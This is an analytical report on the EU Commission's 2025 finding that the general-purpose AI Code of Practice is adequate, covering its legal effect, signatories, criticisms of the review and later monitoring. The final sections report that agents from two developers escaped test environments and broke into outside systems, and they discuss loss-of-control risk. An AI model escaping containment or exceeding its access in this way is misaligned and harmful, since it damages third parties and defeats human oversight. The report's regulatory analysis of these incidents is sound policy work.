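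The adequacy finding concerns the text of the Code, not the conduct of any company. The Commission can still demand information from a signatory, evaluate its model, require it to reduce a risk or recall the model, and impose a fine.

A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code has not necessarily broken the law. The European Commission states in its Q&A on the final Code that the Code "does not impose obligations". For example, if a signatory reports that its model contributed to someone's death 12 days after learning of it, it has missed the Code's ten-day deadline. To fine the company, the Commission would have to show that it had breached the AI Act's own duty to report "without undue delay". The missed deadline would be strong evidence of a breach, but the company could try to show that 12 days was reasonable in the circumstances.

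The harder case is a company that keeps all its commitments under the Code but still breaches the Act because of a gap in the Code. The Commission's Opinion cannot change the Act, so the company must still comply with it. The Act also lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office about infringements of the Act, even if the provider has fully followed the Code.

The signatory would have a serious defence, at least against a fine. The Commission found the Code adequate, encouraged companies to use it, and promised to focus on whether they followed it. EU courts protect legitimate expectations that an authority has created. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a competition case from 2005, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published rules of conduct in an individual case without good reasons. However, the Commission did not promise signatories immunity,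 and EU courts do not protect an expectation that contradicts a clear provision of law.

The finding therefore protects a signatory less where the duty is clear. Article 55 requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which leaves room for judgement. A company that used the Code's exemption for less capable models could reasonably argue that the Commission had accepted this as adequate. But Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing, so a company that did none could hardly defend itself by noting that the Code presents such testing only as an example.

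In either case, the Commission could order the company to correct the problem from then on. The finding protects the company better against a fine for past conduct than against such an order.

### A full signatory, xAI and Meta

The position of an individual company depends on which chapters it has signed.

| Duty | Mistral AI: whole Code | xAI: Safety and Security only | Meta: not signed |
|---|---|---|---|
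| Documentation and copyright policy | Can rely on the Code | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Systemic-risk duties, where they apply | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Other adequate means |
| Public summary of training content | Commission's template | Commission's template | Commission's template |

Mistral has the simplest task, since it can organise its evidence around the Code's commitments. The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time. If Mistral withdrew, it would still have all its duties under the Act, but it would have to explain its compliance in another way.

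xAI's choice raises a legal question that the Act does not clearly answer. Article 56(7) lets providers of models without systemic risk limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties. xAI did the reverse, by signing only the chapter on Article 55. One could argue that, by expressly allowing one kind of partial adherence, the legislators ruled out the others. The Commission accepts xAI's signature and treats the benefits of signing as separate for each chapter.

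The Commission's approach is sensible because Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code for the Article 55 duties alone, and the Safety and Security chapter contains all the commitments that correspond to them. For copyright, xAI must show by its own means that it identifies and respects rightsholders' opt-outs. The Commission suggests that companies in this position compare their measures with the Code, so xAI may end up explaining its copyright measures by comparing them with the chapter it declined to sign.

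The finding does not bind Meta, which refused to sign any of the Code. The Commission found the Code sufficient for compliance, which leaves open whether a company could comply by doing less. For example, the Code normally requires independent evaluators to test systemic-risk models, but Article 55 does not mention independent evaluators. Meta could use its own staff and argue that their tests reflect the state of the art. The Commission could reject that argument, but it would have to show a breach of Article 55 and could not simply cite the Code.

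In exchange for this freedom, non-signatories such as Meta must report their measures to the AI Office and may face extra requests for information. They may also have to give the Office access to their models for evaluation more often, at any stage of a model's life. The Commission says this is because it knows less about how these companies comply.

Meta may still have documentation duties for models it releases openly. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required this of companies whose services have more than 700 million monthly users. For Llama models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta can still sign the Code, since the Commission has set no deadline for joining.

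## Was the review rushed or too deferential?

The evidence supports two criticisms of the assessment. The Commission and the Board reviewed the final Code quickly, to meet a date that the law did not impose on the assessment, and the AI Office judged a text whose drafting it had organised. The evidence does not show that the assessors worked carelessly or gave in to industry. Most published complaints about industry influence concern the drafting of the Code rather than its assessment.

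### The time available

The experts delivered the Code 69 days late. The finding came 22 days later, the day before the duties took effect, so the assessors had at most 16 working days. If the Code had been on time, they would have had 91 days to finish by 1 August, so the delay took away about three-quarters of their time. Communia's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to stakeholders who pushed back against the Code. If that is right, those stakeholders also shortened its review, whether or not they meant to.

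Sixteen days was enough to read the Code closely. A small team of lawyers and engineers could probably compare its twelve commitments with the duties in Articles 53 and 55 in a week or two. But within the sixteen days the Commission also had to write its Opinion, and 27 governments had to form a view and vote.

Belgium voted on 31 July, the Thursday before the duties began, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns*. That is the earliest date a written procedure with a round of comments could have ended. So if the Board used that procedure in full, the AI Office must have had a draft of the Board's assessment ready by about the day it published the Code. If the Office skipped the comments, governments may have had as little as five working days to consider the draft.

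It is not clear when the Board received the final text. The European Commission announced on 10 July that it had received the text, and anyone could read it from that day. The Board had met on 30 June, and the AI Office could have shown members a near-final version then, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The assessors already knew the Code well, which is the best reply to the claim that they rushed the review. The AI Office had followed the Code from the start. The Board received a progress report on 10 December 2024, according to the European Commission's drafting timeline, and its members discussed the third draft in spring 2025.

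However, the third draft was four months old when the final text appeared. The experts wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation, "both externally and internally". They then cut the commitments on systemic risk from sixteen to ten. A government that had studied the third draft would have recognised much of the final Code, but it still had to check what the experts had merged, moved or dropped.

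The Commission published its second code, on labelling AI-generated content, on 10 June 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and the adequacy finding came 29 days later. The first assessment was only a week shorter, even though the Commission was making up for a missed deadline that time. But the Board reviewed the second code's final text at a full meeting on 11 June, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports, while in 2025 it held no such meeting between the first code's publication and the finding. The second finding also came 24 days before the duties it concerned took effect, which left some room for delay if a government had raised a serious problem.

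The assessors could have taken longer in 2025. The Act set no deadline for the assessment, and the AI Office could not enforce the duties for another year. A delay would have left companies that signed the Code unsure for a few weeks whether they could rely on it, which is a fairly small drawback. But the Commission had political reasons to finish before the duties began. It had just refused requests from technology companies and other businesses to delay the rules, according to Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice*. Starting without an approved Code would have strengthened the companies' argument that the rules were not ready.

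### The AI Office's double role

According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office had organised the drafting and given the experts legal advice. Suppose that in February a chair had asked whether the Code could exempt less capable models from its security commitment, and a lawyer in the Office had said yes. In July the Office would have had to decide whether that exemption was compatible with Article 55, and it could have rejected the exemption only by concluding that its own advice was wrong. Nobody outside the process knows whether such an exchange took place, but the arrangement made one likely on some point.

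The Commission had also acted as if it expected a positive result. It invited companies to sign the Code before anyone had assessed it, and 26 had done so by the time Belgium's vote became public. In its guidelines of 18 July, it explained how it would treat signatories of an adequate code. None of this bound the Commission to approve the Code, but a rejection would have embarrassed it and left those 26 companies committed to a code judged inadequate.

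The Commission's defenders can point out that it did not write the Code. Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* makes this point in an article on Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright. The experts and the Office also disagreed at times. In the second draft, the Office added a note suggesting that some of the experts' thinking on systemic risk might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead.

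That disagreement shows the experts had some independence. It also suggests that the Office raised its objections during the drafting. By July it had probably settled the points it cared about most, so the main scrutiny may have happened months before the formal assessment and out of public view. A regulator can reasonably work this way, since fixing a clause in a draft is easier than rejecting a finished code. But outsiders see only the approval, so they can't tell which problems the Office found or which ones it decided to accept.

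The Commission could not have avoided the double role entirely, because Article 56 required the AI Office both to facilitate codes and to assess them. The Board was in a similar position. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Act made the Office and the Board jointly responsible for seeing that the Code covered the duties in the first place (EPRS, 2025).

The Commission could still have asked people who had not worked on the Code to check it. The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, but the Office was still setting it up in the summer of 2025. Officials from another department could instead have compared the Code's commitments with the Act's duties, and the Commission could have published their comparison. That would have answered much of this criticism even if the conclusion had been the same.

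### A complaint about the assessment itself

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout the legislative process, made the most direct complaint about the assessment. He wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen on 29 July 2025, three days before the finding. Bertuzzi reports in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (2025) that Lagodinsky considered the Code's exemption for missing energy data a violation of the Act and wanted the Commission to fix it in the assessment.

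The Commission approved the Code unchanged. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission told Lagodinsky that its role was limited to deciding whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) made his complaint public on 30 October.

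The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). She asked the Commission to address the concerns about energy and to clarify its position that it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act, as Lagodinsky had suggested.

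The Commission's answer to Lagodinsky is partly right. The Act gave the assessors no power to amend a code, so they could not have closed the alleged loophole. But they had to examine the code's parts to judge it as a whole. A code with eleven good commitments and nothing on cybersecurity would not cover Article 55. The Commission seems to have recognised this, since its Opinion discusses particular elements such as the missing performance indicators.

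The Commission may have meant only that it could not accept some parts of the Code and reject others. If it believed that it could not assess individual elements, that would be better evidence of deference than anything the critics have published about lobbying, because the Commission would have largely left the experts who wrote the Code to decide the central question of whether it covered each duty.

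Lagodinsky's procedural point is stronger than his objection on energy, because the Code's exemption for training fits the Act better than he suggests. But the Commission should have been able to explain this to him, and its reference to the Code as a whole did not do so.

The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend changes but cannot annul the finding. In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, Anjinho lists the case among three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration.

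### Did the Board make up its own mind?

The Board depended on the Commission for technical information as well as its secretariat. According to the European Commission's minutes of the March 2025 meeting, members discussing their plans for national authorities mentioned limited resources and difficulty finding technical expertise. At the same meeting, the AI Office's safety team briefed them on recent developments in the technology. A government with no specialists in areas such as evaluating dangerous capabilities would have had to rely heavily on the Office to explain what the Safety and Security chapter required and whether it was enough.

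Some governments evidently wanted to change how the Board worked, however. One member proposed a review of the Board's rules of procedure, several others supported it, and the Board set up a sub-group for it. Another member made suggestions about how detailed the minutes should be, and the Board agreed that members who wanted their position on record would have to say so when they spoke. The minutes do not record what prompted either proposal.

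Belgium's vote is the clearest sign of independence. Vanessa Matz, the Belgian minister for digitalisation, said Belgium had voted against the Code because it offered too few copyright guarantees. Belgium had asked for simpler opt-outs, fair compensation and stricter rules on illegal websites. The Board approved the Code anyway, without the consensus it normally aims for.

According to Matz, Belgium and other European countries had stressed that this was "not the end of the process", and the Commission had acknowledged that the Code might need to be evaluated and amended sooner than the law required. She did not name the other countries or say how they had voted. The Commission mentions neither the Belgian vote nor this concession in its notice of the finding.

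Belgium's objection was only partly about the legal test, since Article 53 does not require companies to compensate authors. The Brussels Times' *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns* reports Belgium's view that stronger commitments in the Code would improve authors' position. That is a reason to want a better code, but only the demand for simpler opt-outs comes close to showing that the Code was inadequate.

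So at least one government examined the Code, disagreed with the Commission and said so publicly. Its dissenting vote shows that the Board did not simply do what its secretariat wanted, but it is little evidence of how closely the other governments examined the Code.

### Lobbying by companies and governments

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, published the most detailed case on lobbying in a joint report on 30 April 2025, drawing on interviews and lobby papers. According to Euronews (2025), the groups concluded that technology companies had more access to the drafting than other participants, "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to push back against the Code.

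In June the two groups prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman about consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet (2025) reports that the groups accused these firms of conflicts of interest.

The European Writers' Council, which took part in the drafting, also criticised the procedures, calling them flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. If they were right, those companies were able to give their views while other participants had no new draft to comment on.

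Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) objected to the content of the drafts. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes a letter to Virkkunen in which MEPs said the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had negotiated. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes what appears to be the same letter and reports that seven MEPs signed it, all of whom had been lead negotiators on the Act for Parliament or for their political groups. They were particularly alarmed that the third draft had made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

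All of this criticism predates 10 July 2025, so it cannot be about the assessment. It would count against the assessors only if lobbying had pushed the Code below what the Act requires and the assessors had accepted the shortfall because of the same pressure.

There is some evidence for the first part. The Code falls short of the Act in places, for example by not making adversarial testing compulsory for every model. But nobody has shown that lobbying caused these gaps, and some look more like ordinary drafting mistakes. There is no public evidence for the second part. The known appeals to the Commission between the Code's publication and the finding include Lagodinsky's letter and the rightsholders' statement, which both pressed it to be stricter.

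The Commission also has a reasonable reply on access. Article 56(3) lets the AI Office invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". The legislators therefore chose to give providers a larger role, which makes some sense because only providers have to carry out the commitments. That role doesn't justify every private meeting, and it made careful assessment of the result by the Commission more important.

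Some leading MEPs were satisfied with the final text. On 16 July Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, called it a "compromise that retains core protections" and said the experts had achieved this despite intense lobbying and time pressure, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they also urged the Commission and the member states to resist efforts to dilute the Code. Their support is useful evidence about the Code because they acknowledged the pressure. But they gave it two weeks before the finding, so it cannot show how well the assessors did their work.

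Political pressure is an even weaker explanation for the approval. The US government had opposed the Code and companies had asked for a delay, yet the Commission kept to its timetable and endorsed it. If the US government or the companies influenced the outcome, they probably did so earlier, by getting the experts to write a milder text.

### The complaint that the Code went too far

Many companies thought the experts had given too much weight to the other side. In a confidential lobby paper from early 2025, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Meta refused to sign the final version, saying it created additional legal uncertainty.

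If these companies were right, the assessors deferred too much to the experts who wrote the Code, rather than to industry. But overreach was hardly a ground for finding a code inadequate, and companies could protect themselves by not signing, which rightsholders could not do. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among Meta's closest competitors, did sign, so it is hard to argue that the Code was unworkable. Their signatures do not prove that they thought the Code matched the Act, since they may have signed mainly to avoid closer supervision.

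Meta's complaint about uncertainty is more persuasive than its complaint about overreach. A company deciding whether to sign needed to know which commitments restated legal duties and which went further, and it could not learn this from the Commission's general conclusion. A published comparison of each measure with the matching duty would have helped both Meta and Lagodinsky, who wanted to know where the Code fell short.

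Both sides can be partly right, since the Code probably goes beyond Article 55 on outside evaluators and falls short of it on cybersecurity. Complaints from both sides therefore aren't evidence that the assessors got the balance right. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), published five days after the finding, predicted that the EU's rules and guidance would remain controversial as many countries moved away from hard regulation of AI.

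### What only unpublished papers could settle

Some of these charges depend on documents that the Commission or the governments hold:

- The message with which the AI Office sent the Board its draft assessment would show how long governments had to consider it.
- The governments' comments and votes would show how many of them examined the Code, how many objected and how many did not reply.
- Any internal comparison of the Code with Articles 53 and 55 would show whether the Office noticed the gaps and why it accepted them.
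- The legal advice to the experts would show whether the Office was in effect reviewing its own opinions.
- Records of meetings between 10 July and 1 August would show whether companies or foreign governments lobbied the assessors directly.

The Office's internal comparison would be the most revealing evidence. If it shows that the Office worked through each duty and recorded its reasons, 22 days would look like enough time. If no such comparison exists, the charge of haste becomes much more serious.

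The experts can't easily explain what happened, because they signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

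## How is the Code's adequacy monitored after the first finding?

The AI Act requires the Commission and the Board to keep checking whether the Code achieves its objectives. Sixteen months after the finding, they do not appear to have published an evaluation. The Commission has collected information from signatories, and since 2 August 2026 it can compel them to provide it. It has used its new powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic, two signatories whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026.

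### The duty to monitor

The monitoring duty in Article 56(6) covers a code's objectives and its contribution to the proper application of the Act, according to the 2024 text on ai-act-law.eu. The Board still shares this duty after the July 2026 amendment.

Unlike the adequacy assessment, monitoring needs evidence of what companies have done. A code could be adequate and still fail in practice, for instance if every signatory wrote a careful Safety and Security Framework and then ignored it.

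The Act requires the Commission and the Board to monitor the Code "regularly", but it sets no interval and attaches no automatic consequence to a poor result. The duty to publish covers only the "assessment of the adequacy of the codes". On a literal reading, the Commission and the Board could monitor the Code for years without publishing the results, as long as they published any new assessment of adequacy.

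They also have to decide what to measure. According to Zacherl's online edition of the Code, its overarching objective is to improve the internal market, promote trustworthy AI and support innovation, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. That is too broad to test, but the Code's specific objectives are narrower. The first is to guide companies in demonstrating compliance, which the Commission could test by checking how often signatories' evidence was good enough to rely on.

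For most other purposes, the lack of performance indicators is a handicap. If reports of serious incidents doubled in a year, the cause could be more dangerous models or more honest companies, and the Code provides no agreed way to tell which.

### What reaches the AI Office

The Code and the Act give the AI Office several sources of information:

| Source | What the Office learns | Main weakness |
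|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Frameworks | How a company plans to manage systemic risk | They describe plans, not conduct |
| Model Reports | Test results and the company's reasons for releasing a model | The company chooses most tests and sets the risk tiers |
| Serious-incident reports | Harm to which a model probably contributed, and the response | The company has to notice the connection |
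| Model documentation | How a company built and trained a model | The Office has to ask for it |
| Compliance dialogues | How a company explains its practices | The Office hears mainly the company's side |
| Whistleblowers and business customers | Suspected breaches | Someone has to come forward |

The first three sources cover only models with systemic risk. For the Transparency and Copyright chapters, the Office depends mostly on its own requests and on complaints.

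According to an FAQ from the European Commission, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since 2025, to improve how those providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission calls these talks its first tool of choice. They can fix a problem faster than a formal case, but outsiders cannot tell what the Office asked for or whether the company agreed.

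Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says its purpose is the coherent application of the Code. The taskforce should help reveal unclear commitments, because companies that interpret the same measure differently will have to compare their interpretations. It is less suited to judging whether the Code works, since a finding that it does not would reflect badly on the member companies.

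Three further channels opened when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers at AI companies, a channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a tool for everyone else to file complaints about infringements by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises. No channel is plainly designed for someone like a photographer who suspects that a developer ignored her opt-out while training a model.

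The Scientific Panel, which did not yet exist when the Commission assessed the Code in 2025, now has 60 independent experts. If a simple majority agrees to issue an alert about a model, the Commission can request information, evaluate the model and request measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The alerts give people outside the AI Office a way to start an inquiry, which they did not have during the 2025 assessment.

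The Board shares the duty to monitor but is in a weaker position to do so, because the Code requires companies to send their Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, not to the Board. The national governments represented on the Board therefore rely largely on the Office for information about signatories' conduct.

### No published evaluation by December 2026

A web search for the wording of Article 56(6) found no evaluation of the Code, although one could exist under another title. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the Board's members discussed AI capabilities, incidents, the automation of AI research and national enforcement, and endorsed new rules of procedure. It does not mention an evaluation of the Code, and neither does the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the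 panel's discussions five days later.

The closest thing to follow-up work is guidance on particular commitments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the commitment's three measures and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also gives companies a detailed checklist for the measure on dividing responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. The AI Office has also reported on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

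Such guidance is useful to companies. It is also indirect evidence about the Code, because a measure leaves a good deal open if companies need a legal analysis and a checklist to know what to prioritise. But the guidance explains the commitments without examining whether they have changed what companies do.

The lack of an evaluation does not clearly breach the Act, because "regularly" is vague and the Commission could not compel anyone to answer its questions for most of the period. The Commission expects the Code to be updated every two years, with the first update due by about the summer of 2027. A published evaluation before then would let rightsholders, researchers and governments debate the evidence, instead of seeing only which commitments the drafters changed.

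### What changed on 2 August 2026

Before the Commission could enforce the Act, it depended on companies to cooperate. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines. It can fine a company for obstruction alone. In The Next Web's article, Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin lists refusing an information request, giving misleading answers and blocking an evaluation as forms of obstruction.

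Within days, on 10 August, an implementing regulation entered into force. It sets out how providers must give access to their models, how the Commission selects independent experts to help with evaluations, and how it opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, and that the Commission reserved the right to interview the companies' staff.

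The power to evaluate models is probably the most valuable one for monitoring. Until August, the Office could read in a Model Report that a model had failed a set of hacking challenges, and ask questions. Now it can run the challenges itself. If its results differ widely from the company's, either the company tested badly or the Code's testing standards allow too much variation.

The Commission doesn't intend to use these powers routinely. Its FAQ says that the dialogues will continue and may intensify, and that the AI Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

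The Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code also limits what it will learn about the Code's adequacy. Checking adherence will not show whether the Code lacks commitments that the Act's duties call for. For example, a company that used the Code's security exemption and left its model open to tampering would pass. To detect such gaps, the Commission would also have to examine whether companies that kept every commitment had met their duties under the Act.

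### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers in August, when it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen did not say which companies received the requests. The copyright requests are notable because the Copyright chapter involves little regular reporting.

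The requests came a few weeks after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euractiv's coverage indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act, so at least one formal reporting channel seems to have worked.

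Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Scientific Panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October. The Commission asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their risk assessment and security.

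On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### What such a case could show

An investigation could reveal a gap in the Code, a signatory's failure to follow it, or a limit of the Act itself. Only a gap in the Code would count directly against the finding of adequacy.

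The Code addresses agents. Loss of control is one of its four specified risks, and the European Commission points to several passages in the Safety and Security chapter on autonomy and the use of models as agents. Any gap is more likely to concern the period before release, because the Code's tests are lighter then and its security commitment is mainly about protecting the model from attackers, rather than protecting others from the model.

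Suppose investigators found that a company had run all those tests and taken every security measure in the Code, but an agent had still reached the internet and attacked someone. If this meant the company had breached Article 55 of the Act despite complying with the Code, it would show that the Code was inadequate on this point, on the most defensible reading of "cover".

After an accident, the Commission would probably find it easier to blame the company than the Code. The Code forbids proceeding with unacceptable risk and requires an "appropriate" safety margin, and this wording is so flexible that almost any misjudgement can look like a breach. That makes it hard to prove the Code itself inadequate.

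There is some support for blaming the company in the OpenAI case. In its statement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN expert body, drew the immediate lesson that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". The panel also found that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, and feared that today's safeguards may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. If the panel is right, a company could follow good practice carefully and still lose control of an agent. Neither finding is about the Code, but the one about safeguards is more worrying for it because many of the Code's commitments rely on the state of the art.

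The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, and legal experts doubted in October that it applied, because both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc's article also reports the opposing view, from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports that view, because the systemic risks it covers include those from a model's development. It would be odd to require companies to manage those risks but exempt most of the work that creates them.

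If the exemption applies, the companies may have broken commitments under the Code without breaking the law. The Code would then go further than the Act on this point, and it would be up to the legislators to fix this.

The Commission may never have to choose between these explanations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. In EU competition law, a similar procedure ends cases without a formal finding of infringement. OpenAI, for example, could promise stricter isolation for its tests, and the case could close without a decision on whether the Code already required it.
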